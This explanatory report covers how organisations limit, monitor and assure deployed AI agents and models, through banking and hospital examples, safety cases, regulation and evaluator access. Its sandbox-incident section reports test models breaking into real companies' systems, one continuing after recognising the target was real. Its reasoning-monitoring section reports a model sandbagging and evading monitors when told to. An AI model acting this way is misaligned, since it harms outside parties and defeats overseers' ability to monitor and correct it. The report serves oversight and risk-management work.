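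This reply works for a hospital with a safety team. It is much less convincing for a clinic with three doctors, which can rent the same model but can't spare weeks to label messages and write hostile letters. The clinic can at least ask the product's vendor which forbidden outcomes they tested, how the product performed against hidden instructions, and what share of legitimate medical questions it refused. The reply doesn't help a member of the public who asks a general chatbot about a medicine, because no deployer stands between that person and the chatbot.

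## Limiting and monitoring AI agents at work in an organisation

Once the hospital's tool can book appointments, it is an agent, and it needs limits on what it can do as well as checks on what it writes. Most of these limits are ordinary engineering. Banks, for example, already restrict what each employee can see, require a second signature on large payments and record who changed what, and they can apply much the same controls to agents.

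### What UK financial firms told their regulators

In May 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in the UK, issued a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury. They judged that frontier models could already do more in cybersecurity than a skilled practitioner, and do it faster and more cheaply. They told firms to make sure boards understand the risk, fix weaknesses faster, keep track of software from suppliers, control access to networks and data, and be ready to recover quickly from an attack. The statement is mainly about attackers who use AI and creates no new expectations, but the access controls that would slow an attacker's agent also limit the damage a firm's own agent can do.

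In September the FCA published a review of how firms were using frontier models to find weaknesses in their own systems. Firms said the value depended more on the harness than on the model. Without specialist tools, knowledge of the firm's systems and experts to check the output, a model could produce a long list of flaws that were technically possible but hard to confirm or act on. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* (2026), a companion article on harness engineering, more cautiously suggests that the benefits may depend as much on the harness as on the model. It draws on discussions in a forum the Bank set up in July for the country's most important financial institutions.

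Neither publication measures outcomes. The FCA summarised what firms told it and did not compare different models in the same harness or the same model in different harnesses. Firms that all rent one of a few similar models would also tend to notice the harness more, because the harness is what differs between them. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores for Astra are more direct evidence that a harness matters, since the model was the same in both, but they come from puzzle games.

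Firms also told the FCA that they were finding weaknesses faster than they could repair them. Suppose a bank's agent reports 200 possible weaknesses a week and experts dismiss 60% of them. If engineers can repair 50 of the remaining 80, the backlog grows by 30 a week and reaches 300 after ten weeks. A better model would make the backlog grow faster. The bank cannot safely ignore minor weaknesses, because frontier models can, according to the firms, combine several of them into a serious attack. Some firms now decide what to repair first by asking which service an attack would disrupt, instead of relying on severity ratings.

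### Setting an agent's permissions

Suppose a bank builds an agent to handle disputed card payments. A customer writes that a shop has charged her twice. The agent reads her message, finds the transactions, checks the shop's records, decides whether to refund her and writes back. Each dispute takes about 20 steps, and the agent handles 100 disputes a day.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access it needs for its current job. An agent handling a customer's complaint has to read that customer's transactions, but it doesn't need to read anyone else's, change an address or pay a new account. If it can refund only the original card, and never more than £500, neither a mistake nor a hidden instruction in a customer's message can make it send £50,000 to a stranger.

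The payment system should enforce the £500 limit, because a model may not follow a written instruction to stay below it. Singapore's IMDA, the agency behind the testing pilot, gives similar advice in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which it updated in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA prefers fixed limits in software to instructions in a prompt, and suggests more monitoring or human review where fixed limits are impossible.

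Tight permissions leave some work to staff. If a customer's card has expired, the agent can't refund it, and an employee has to take over. Ten cases a day at 15 minutes each would take two and a half hours of staff time, so the bank may be tempted to give the agent wider access. The Bank of England describes a similar trade-off for agents that look for security flaws. These agents work better when they can read a firm's source code and details of its systems, but the same information would help an attacker who took over the model or the harness.

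Two of IMDA's case studies describe companies that narrowly limit what their agents can do. At Bank of Singapore, part of the banking group OCBC, agents read clients' tax, property and company documents and draft a memo on the source of each client's wealth. They start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and they cannot approve a client or make a credit decision. By default, the drug company MSD lets agents that come with purchased software work only within that software, because the supplier may not have fully tested what they do in other systems. A hospital whose patient-record system has a built-in agent could apply the same rule.

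The agent also needs its own identity. If it uses an employee's login, the records will show her issuing 100 refunds a day, and the bank cannot lock the agent out without locking her out too. IMDA recommends linking each agent to a responsible person or department, recording on whose behalf it acts, and keeping a central list so that nobody forgets about old agents. It also advises against letting people give an agent more access than they have themselves. The main difficulty is that many login systems are designed for one person with fixed permissions, so they handle an agent poorly if it works for several people or starts other agents.

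### Testing in isolation, and how it has failed

A sandbox is an environment where an agent can act without affecting anything outside it. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* distinguishes three kinds of isolation: limits on the tools an agent can use, barriers between the agent and the computer it runs on, and limits on the network it can reach. The bank's sandbox might be a copy of its payment system with invented customers and no connection to the card networks, so that a test refund moves no money.

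Engineers have to build this copy and update it whenever the real system changes. Invented records may be unrealistically tidy, as in any test, but using real ones would put customers' data at risk.

Even specialists can get isolation wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that the company's models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. The tests used an environment from Irregular, a firm that evaluates AI models. In each test, the model's task was to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic's instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. The models broke into the real systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting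 weak passwords. The two organisations Anthropic was able to reach had not noticed the break-ins before it contacted them.

Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during a test by Irregular in May, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*. Irregular said the internet access was unintentional and that it had told the affected laboratories in late July, as Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports.

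| Model | What it did | What it did when there were signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Took login details and reached a database at a company that shared the fictional target's name | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | Considered the possibility, then decided that it was in a simulation |
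| An unreleased Anthropic model (one run) | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped |
| Gemini (three cases) | Guessed a password in one case and used login details it found online in the others | Stopped, according to Google |

Meta also disclosed a case linked to Irregular's tests. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Meta said the model had neither escaped a secure environment nor carried out an advanced attack.

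Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler then wrote that two such disclosures did not establish an industry pattern. The later cases from Meta and Google add less evidence of a pattern than their number suggests, because Irregular said the fault in Google's test was the same one that had affected other laboratories. These cases are better evidence that one supplier's mistake can affect several customers than that every laboratory's isolation is weak.

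Anthropic considers its incidents closer to a failure of the harness and of operations than to a failure of the model's alignment. The incidents could not have happened without an open connection, but that does not explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 went to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour. The company says the safeguards on its released models, which it had switched off for these tests, would have blocked what the models did. It was arranging for METR to review the incidents independently.

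A hospital could easily make the same kind of mistake, even though it is unlikely to test whether its agent can hack. Suppose it tests its booking agent in a copy of the appointment system, and nobody notices that the copy is still connected to the live text-message service. Three hundred patients could then receive messages about appointments that don't exist.

Someone should therefore try every connection from inside the sandbox before the agent does. If a test message reaches a phone or an outside website loads, the test should not start. When a hospital or bank hires a testing firm, the contract should name the person who closes the network and a different person who checks it. Invented companies should have web addresses ending in ".test" or ".invalid", which internet standards reserve so that no real organisation can own them. The instructions should list the systems the agent may touch.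 Anthropic thinks a clear list would probably have kept Claude off the internet, but the connection should still be closed even when there is a list.

### How much a person can approve

Suppose each of the 20 steps in a card dispute goes right 99% of the time. The chance that all of them go right is:

0.99²⁰ = about 0.82, or 82%

If errors are independent, about 18 of the day's 100 disputes will therefore contain at least one. Fewer will if the errors cluster in a few difficult disputes. Some errors will be harmless, such as a misspelt name in an internal note, and the agent may correct others itself. But an early mistake can spoil everything after it. If the agent picks the wrong transaction at step three, it may perform the next 17 steps perfectly and still refund the wrong amount.

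A person could catch many of these errors by reviewing the agent's actions before they take effect. The agent takes 2,000 actions a day, and 100 of them are decisions to refund or refuse a customer. At three minutes each, reviewing those decisions takes five hours a day.

| What a person approves | Approvals a day | Time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Every action | 2,000 | 100 hours |
| Every decision to refund or refuse | 100 | 5 hours |
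| Only decisions on claims above £50 (30 of the 100 in this example) | 30 | 1.5 hours |

Approving every action would take more than a dozen full-time staff and probably cost more than handling the disputes by hand. With the £50 rule, the agent settles the other 70 claims alone. A wrong decision on one of them costs the bank or the customer at most £50, so the total at risk is £3,500 a day. The bank might accept that. But £50 matters much more to some customers than to the bank, and customers would need an easy way to appeal.

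The five-hour estimate also assumes that the reviewer stays attentive. After several weeks in which most decisions were right, a reviewer may start to approve each one in 20 seconds and finish the day's work in 33 minutes, which looks like an improvement. If a careful reviewer catches 15 of the 18 faulty disputes and a hurried one catches five, the number missed rises from three to 13, though the records would still show that a person had approved every decision.

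IMDA suggests keeping approval requests short, making the risk clear, and asking for a written reason when the action is high-risk. It also suggests tracking how long reviewers take and how often they overrule the agent. A low overrule rate could mean that the agent is good or that nobody is checking. The bank can find out which by mixing in some decisions it knows are wrong, as the hospital did with dates, and removing them before they take effect. Dividing the five hours among three people would also help, but all three would need training.

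Reducing errors earlier can save more time than adding reviewers. If simple code that checks the amount, account and date raises the reliability of each step from 99% to 99.9%, about 98 of the 100 disputes will be free of errors instead of 82. IMDA advises that a fixed workflow may be better than an agent for some jobs.

Organisations can also save reviewers' time by sorting an agent's work by risk. The automation company Dayos did this for its internal IT requests, according to one of IMDA's case studies. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles the safest 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent finds the likely cause and proposes a repair, but an engineer has to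 approve it. The agent does not handle the riskiest 10%, which include security changes. Dayos sells the platform it used to build the agent, and the case study reports an annual saving of $121,000 on licences but no error rate.

### Logs, automated review and the way back

A complete log records what the agent read, which tools it used, what it sent to each tool, what came back, and who approved the result. Suppose the bank learns that its agent has been misreading payments in yen, which has no pence or cents, and refunding a hundredth of what the bank owed. With a log, staff can find every customer affected since the agent started, instead of waiting for complaints. The log will also contain a great deal of private information, so the bank has to pay to store it, restrict who can read it and delete old records. It should keep the log where the agent cannot change it.

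Logs are of little use unless someone reads them, but people can't read everything, so software has to review the whole log first and pass the suspicious parts to a person. Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April, but the company found them only in July, when it went back through 141,006 test runs. Six of those runs involved a break-in, and a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

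The bank could start with simple rules that raise an alarm if the agent contacts a system outside its approved list, refunds more than the customer paid, or sends several refunds to the same card in a day. A language model can look for less obvious problems, such as a refusal that contradicts the evidence in the file, but this brings back the problem of false alarms and adds computing costs. The bank also has to decide how quickly to review the agent's actions. An overnight check is cheaper than a live one, but it finds a bad refund only after the money has gone.

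When an alarm is real, staff need a way to stop the agent and undo what it has done. They can stop it by disabling its account and cancelling any pending actions. Undoing is harder, because the bank can correct its own records but cannot unsend an email. One solution is to hold each refund for an hour before releasing it. Customers wait slightly longer, but staff can cancel a mistaken refund before the money leaves the bank.

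The bank should practise stopping the agent before an emergency. On a quiet day, staff can stop it halfway through a dispute and time how long that takes. They should look for customers who received a refund but no explanation, and check that the agent doesn't pay the same refund twice when it restarts. They should also check whether people can handle the disputes while the agent is off. At 15 minutes each, 100 disputes take 25 hours. If the bank has cut its disputes team to one person, it can't keep the agent off for even a day, and managers will be reluctant to stop it when they should. IMDA also raises the concern of staff losing their skills once agents have taken over the work.

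### What a model's written reasoning can reveal

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. If a bank's agent refunds £480 instead of £48, the action log might show the wrong amount, while the reasoning might show that the agent misread the decimal point in a scanned receipt. In that case, the bank should check its other scanned receipts too. However, an organisation that rents a model often receives only a summary of the reasoning, or none.

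Anthropic's incidents show how useful an agent's full reasoning can be. The actions alone could not have shown whether Opus 4.7 had identified its target as a real company. Its reasoning showed that it had done so in all four runs, but in two of them it then concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Mythos 5 shows why monitoring a model's reasoning is not a reliable safeguard by itself. The model first wrote that publishing its software package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. A monitor that accepted this reasoning would have concluded that the model was doing its assigned task. A simple rule against outside connections would have raised an alarm whatever the model believed.

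Reasoning can also become less informative from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release in September, reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on a test without its monitors noticing, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that OpenAI's system card calls the change a "substantial decrease".

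These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, so they show what Astra can do under pressure but are little guide to how often it would hide something from a bank. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was concealing messages inside innocent-looking text. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. If the system that raised those flags relied on the models' reasoning, Astra may have received fewer partly because its reasoning revealed less.

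Some safety experts worry more about the models that will follow Astra than about Astra itself. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times and so can do more of its work before writing anything. Fortune (2026) reports fears that other companies will take the technique further, until nobody can read how a model reached its decision. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for readable reasoning.

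A deployer can still use the reasoning to investigate a mistake, but it should not treat innocent-looking reasoning as proof that nothing is wrong. Before switching to the next version of a model, it should ask what reasoning it will receive. It also cannot leave all the checking to the developer. OpenAI now monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use it with tools. That might catch an agent trying to get around its restrictions, but the bank has to check for itself whether the shop in a dispute has already refunded the customer, because OpenAI has no reason to know.

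## Turning the evidence into a decision to deploy

The hospital now has test results, a list of attacks that worked and a plan for monitoring the tool, but it still has to decide whether to launch. Knowing that the tool missed 5% of recommended follow-ups isn't enough to decide, because staff working without the tool might miss more or fewer. In a safety case, the hospital writes down why its results justify the decision.

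A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the tool finds at least 95% of the follow-ups recommended in typed English reports". Evidence is a result or a record, such as a count of misses. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim, for example that the testers used every report that arrived in an ordinary month. Assumptions are conditions the argument relies on without proof, for example that radiologists will keep writing reports in the same way. A large claim usually rests on several smaller ones, so engineers often draw the case as a tree.

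Safety cases sometimes omit the argument that links their evidence to their claims. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points to a framework for frontier AI in which the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence. A reader of such a case can see that the tests went well but isn't told why they were the right tests.

### From nuclear power to frontier models

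Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and offshore energy, carmaking and healthcare later adopted them. Aviation has a similar tradition. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes DO-178C, an aircraft software standard under which developers document their work throughout the software's life so that regulators can audit it. Researchers began proposing safety cases for frontier AI in about 2024, citing their use in these older industries as the reason. The UK's AISI made them a research topic that year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety policies.

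Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that the AI researchers adopted the term "safety case" but left out most of the discipline. A traditional safety case begins before anyone designs the system and continues until its owner retires it. The AI versions mostly address one decision, whether to release a finished model. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, and getting through testing without a crash is only part of the evidence. For a frontier model, an early choice might be whether to adopt a design that improves performance but makes the model's reasoning harder to read. OpenAI later faced much the same question with Astra.

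Feakins and colleagues also object to how narrowly some of this work defines harm. One influential framework counts only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They question whether a model that pursues the wrong goal is a hazard only when it causes harm on that scale. A hospital could not use this definition, because it would exclude a missed tumour.

Their criticism is persuasive about what the AI safety cases leave out, but they offer no evidence that fuller ones would make AI systems safer. They also concede that many of the older industries' quantitative methods may not work on large neural networks. A year earlier, AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) had taken the opposing view that nuclear power is a poor model because its technology changes slowly, and that finance and cybersecurity offer more useful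 lessons. Rapid change in AI is a good reason not to copy a process that takes years, but it also makes a safety case go out of date sooner, so one written at launch should not be left unchanged.

The hospital cannot influence how the developer trains its model. It can still begin its own safety case before choosing a supplier, when it is easy to change the design or abandon the project.

### Clinical safety cases in England

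England's health service has required something similar for ordinary health software since 2009. The DCB0129 standard applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to hospitals and other organisations that use the software. Manufacturers must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

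The documents include a risk management plan, a clinical safety case report and a hazard log, which records each hazard from its discovery through the measures against it and later monitoring. NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers to make these documents good enough for the buyer to carry out its own risk assessment. This division of work is sensible because the supplier knows the product and the hospital knows its clinics. A hospital that builds its own tool would probably have to do both jobs, without a clinical safety case from the company that trained the underlying model.

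The current versions of the clinical risk management standards date from 2018, and their legal force is weaker than some official guidance suggests. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that compliance is "legally required", but the review explains that health bodies must "have regard to" the standards. Parliament has since created a stronger duty to comply and extended it to IT suppliers. Future revisions of the standards are likely to use those powers.

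NHS England is reviewing both standards and accepts that they do not cover AI adequately. It held 11 focus groups in 2025, all of which wanted the standards to remain mandatory and named AI governance as a gap. A public consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*, and NHS England will publish a response before it revises the standards. Until then, a hospital can comply with the 2018 version without having a plan for a model that its supplier keeps changing.

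### What banks add

The central idea of SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk from US bank supervisors, was "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve defined this as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get them fixed. Effective challenge depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence. A review therefore doesn't qualify if the reviewer is a junior analyst who finds a serious flaw but can't delay the launch, or a senior manager whose bonus depends on the launch.

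Banks often organise this work into three lines of defence. The team that owns the model manages its risks, a separate risk team tests and challenges it, and internal auditors check that both did their jobs. ValidMind's *SR 11-7* (2026), a software vendor's guide, describes this structure as a major part of the 2011 guidance. At the hospital, the three lines could be the team that built the tool, a clinical safety officer from another department, and the auditors.

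The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. Under the new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, banks should still subject models to effective challenge and validate the models they buy, even when the seller withholds the code or data. But the guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

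A footnote in the model risk guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that banks still have to manage the risks under their general duties. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticized the change for leaving bankers to work out the details themselves.

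On 4 November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, filled part of the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners. The title comes from the US government's new term for AI. The framework describes what examiners may ask banks about, including a system's permitted uses, its safeguards and how the bank would recover from a failure. It creates no new rules and doesn't include a self-assessment for banks.

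Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes a framework that sorts AI uses into four tiers of risk, based more on their consequences and the system's autonomy than on how advanced the technology is. The lowest tier covers tools that people control and that expose no customer or financial data, and the highest covers systems that act with significant autonomy and could affect customers or money.

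### A short safety case for the hospital's tool

Suppose the hospital has run its tool silently for a month on 4,000 reports, 800 of which recommended a follow-up. The tool missed 40 recommendations that staff found, and staff missed 24 that the tool found. In a separate exercise, clinicians accepted 12 of 20 planted errors. The hospital wants to show that, on typed English reports, clinicians using the tool will miss no more recommendations than they do now.

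| Supporting claim | Evidence | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The model in use is the one the hospital tested | Version number from the supplier | The developer's word |
| Hidden instructions in letters rarely change a summary | Published attack rates and 1,000 local attempts | Partly the developer's word, mainly local tests |
| The tool finds recommendations that staff overlook | 24 cases in the silent month | Local tests |
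| The tool calculates dates correctly | Code that checked each step on reports set aside for testing | Local tests |
| Clinicians notice when the tool misses something | 8 of 20 planted errors caught | Staff behaviour |
| Handwritten and foreign-language letters go to a person instead | A written rule and spot checks | Staff behaviour |

The weakest link is the claim that clinicians notice the tool's misses. If they accept 60% of its errors, as they did in the exercise, they will miss:

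40 × 0.60 = 24 recommendations a month

That is the same number they miss now, even assuming they act on every extra recommendation the tool finds, so the hospital can't yet support its main claim. The test was also small. With only twenty planted errors, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which would mean between 14 and 32 missed recommendations. The planted errors were wrong dates, which clinicians can see and question. They may overlook missing recommendations more often, because nothing on the screen shows that one is missing.

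More training might help, but safety engineers try to remove a hazard or reduce it by design before they rely on people to be careful. The hospital could add simple code that looks for phrases such as "repeat CT" or "in three months". Whenever the tool reports no recommendation but the code finds one of these phrases, a clinician would read the whole report. If this recovers 30 of the 40 misses, clinicians who trusted every remaining summary would miss ten recommendations instead of 24. The main claim would then depend much less on clinicians' attention. The team should confirm the figure on new reports, because it chose the phrases after seeing the original misses.

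Someone has to decide whether ten of these recommendations a month is acceptable. UK safety law uses the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", so an organisation keeps reducing it until the effort and expense of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If clinicians spent two minutes reading each of the 4,000 reports in full, they would need about 133 hours a month, or 13 hours for each of the ten recommendations, and would lose most of the tool's benefit. A medical director could reasonably accept the remaining risk, but should do so in a signed document that states the figure of ten a month.

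### Deciding in advance when to retest or stop

The hospital can set thresholds in advance for errors, incidents and updates, as frontier developers do for dangerous capabilities. If it waits until something goes wrong, staff will already depend on the tool, and the people who championed it will have reasons to call the problem a one-off.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A new model version, or a change to the tool's instructions, guidelines or report format | Retest before the change takes effect |
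| Two or more missed recommendations in a monthly check of 200 reports | Check another 500 reports within a week |
| Clinicians accept more than five of 20 planted errors | Restrict the tool to summaries, and have staff work out the dates |
| A hidden instruction in a real letter changes a summary | Stop using the tool on outside letters |
| A patient is harmed after the tool and a clinician both miss a recommendation | Suspend the tool for that type of report and investigate |
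| The supplier cannot say which model the tool is using | Withdraw the tool |

Another hospital might set these numbers differently. A monthly check of 200 reports would include about 40 with recommendations. If the improved tool misses ten in 800, a trigger of two misses would cause a false alarm about once a year. If the miss rate rose to 5%, that trigger would catch the change in about 60% of months. A trigger of one miss would catch it sooner but cause false alarms in about 40% of months, and staff might learn to ignore it.

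Each trigger needs a named person with the authority to act on it the same day. US examiners were asking banks about "kill switches" for AI systems before the OCC published its framework, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*.

### Why a silent update matters

The hospital's evidence is about the version it tested. If the supplier replaces the model without telling the hospital, the safety case will describe a system the hospital no longer uses, even if the product's name and price stay the same.

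Switching to a better model can still cause a failure. Suppose the hospital's added code identifies summaries with no follow-up by searching for the exact words "no recommendation found", but the new model writes "none stated". The code no longer sends those reports to a clinician, and the 30 recommendations a month that it used to recover are missed again. The developer's tests might correctly show that the new model reads medical reports more accurately, but the developer wouldn't know about the hospital's code.

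The OCC's framework addresses the same problem. Testing a system once may not be enough if updates or another company's modifications change its behaviour, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds that vendors may change the underlying model while the bank's contract stays the same. Examiners may therefore ask whether vendors must warn the bank first, as PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) reports.

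A hospital can ask for a fixed model version and, say, 60 days' notice of any change, which gives it time to rerun its tests. This is a temporary solution, because developers eventually retire old versions. The hospital can also run the same 50 reports through the tool every night and compare the results. The wording will vary slightly even without an update, so the comparison should focus on the dates, the recommendations and any fixed phrases that other software relies on. The old test results can serve as a baseline for the new version.

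### Who is answerable under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives the main duties for a high-risk system to its provider. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A hospital that builds its own tool is therefore the provider, even if another company trained the model. If the hospital buys a finished product, the seller is normally the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

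Under Article 25, a hospital that buys an AI system becomes its provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Using a general office chatbot to choose follow-up dates could count as such a change of purpose. The original supplier would then have to cooperate and share necessary information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components. The hospital could include its demand for notice of updates in that agreement.

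Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must also report serious incidents and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months is too short for this hospital, because if the tool misses a recommendation to repeat a scan in a year, the error may go unnoticed until after the hospital has deleted the log.

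These duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date is for uses the Act itself lists, such as credit scoring, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. A tool that only shortens reports might not be high-risk. One that suggests when a patient should have another scan is more likely to count as a medical device that needs outside assessment, which would make it high-risk.

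Neither article determines who compensates an injured patient. The EU abandoned a proposed law on AI liability in 2025, so compensation depends on other European and national law. In some places, following common practice may not protect the hospital from liability. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 US case in which a tugboat's owners were at fault for not fitting a working radio receiver, although other tugs commonly had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo at risk. A hospital that leaves out a cheap check could similarly face the question of whether it was at fault, even if other hospitals leave it out too.

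### When the safety case is only paperwork

A team that has already decided to launch can write a safety case to justify the decision. Safety engineers call this "paper safety". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticises safety cases for their effect on how developers think, and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence, from the start of development. This answers his criticism in principle, but a company under pressure to release a model may still write the safety case last.

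Formal safety procedures have failed to prevent disasters in industries with far more experience than AI. A Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although the aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. Kierans and colleagues describe a similar failure before the 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster, when Japanese officials and companies followed formal procedures but overlooked what researchers later called "uncomfortable knowledge".

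Kierans and colleagues want organisations to record how they dealt with safety problems, which risks they accepted and why, and to involve people with different expertise. AI Frontiers recommends both internal and external auditors, so that two independent groups look for faults. These proposals are plausible, but an organisation could reduce any of them to paperwork. NHS England's focus groups discussed standards that already require safety documents, and said that compliance checks were too weak and that consequences should be clearer.

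Effective challenge is probably the most useful remedy for the hospital, because it gives someone the power to change the outcome. The clinical safety officer should see the safety case before the hospital announces a launch date, have time to repeat some of the tests, and be able to delay the launch. She should also write down her strongest objection, and the medical director should have to answer it in the same document. If nobody can name a change, restriction or delay that resulted from the safety case, it was probably a formality. In the example, the hospital added the code because its first safety case failed.

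A clinic with three doctors may have nobody independent enough to do this, and would need help from a larger hospital or a regional health body. Even the best internal reviewer can't verify the first row of the hospital's table, because she has to take the developer's word for which model is running and what the developer knows about its faults. She can still repeat the tests on scan reports and watch how clinicians use the tool.

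## Giving public bodies access to models, records and staff

A public body could check a developer's claims about a model on behalf of every hospital, bank and ministry that uses it, but only if the public body has more access than a customer. It can test models before release, ask for deeper access to them, place evaluators inside the company, rely on an outside audit, or hire people who have worked at the company.

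| Kind of access | What it reveals | What stays hidden | Who can withdraw it | A real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | How the model behaves | How the company trained it, how staff use it internally, later changes | The developer, or its government | AISI tested GPT-6 Astra but not Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| Deeper access to the model | What it can do without safeguards, and some of its internal workings | The company's decisions and unshared test results | The developer | METR received a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual guardrails |
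| Evaluators inside the company | Live systems and working habits | Anything the company keeps off limits, and events after they leave | The developer, unless a contract or law prevents it | A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system |
| Outside audit | Records, and whether the company's claims are true | Whatever the auditor does not ask for or the company conceals | The developer, if the audit is voluntary | METR reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports |
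| Hiring or borrowing staff | How the work is really done | Whatever they have promised to keep secret, and anything newer than their last day | The employee, or the employer who lent them | AISI recruits technical experts despite lower pay |

The METR cases show what developers have allowed a private tester to do. A government might get more or less.

### How much of the model testers can reach

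Two companies that say they gave AISI access can mean very different things. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) ask how much of the model the testers can reach, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have to test it.

With black-box access, testers send the model prompts and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. White-box access is full access, including the ability to retrain the model. The extra access is particularly useful for finding rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous reply once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks 1,000 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing it. But if she can read the model's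 probabilities, she can calculate how likely that reply is without waiting for it to appear.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the test results |

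Charnock and colleagues proposed these levels partly because the EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define what that means in practice. In their reading, the levels match the standards that the Code mentions.

A company can switch off a model's safeguards for testers without giving them access to its internals, so even black-box testers might receive a version that never refuses and has no safety classifiers. If testers can use only the commercial product after its release, refusals may hide dangerous abilities, usage limits may keep testers from running enough tests, and harm may already have begun.

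Short deadlines can limit a test as much as restricted access does. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators might get no time before a model's release, less than a week, or more than 20 working days. AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That may be enough time to run tests they have already built, but it is probably too little to design a new test, find and fix its faults, and run it again.

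Companies have some good reasons to limit access. A tester can sometimes work out a model's size and design from its next-word probabilities. A malicious tester could use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack, and someone who reviews several companies could accidentally pass know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire, reading rooms on company premises, and interfaces that let testers study a model's internals without copying it. They think such measures can probably control the risks, because other industries already use many of them, but concede that some of the newer technical tools are still too slow or cumbersome for reliable use at scale.

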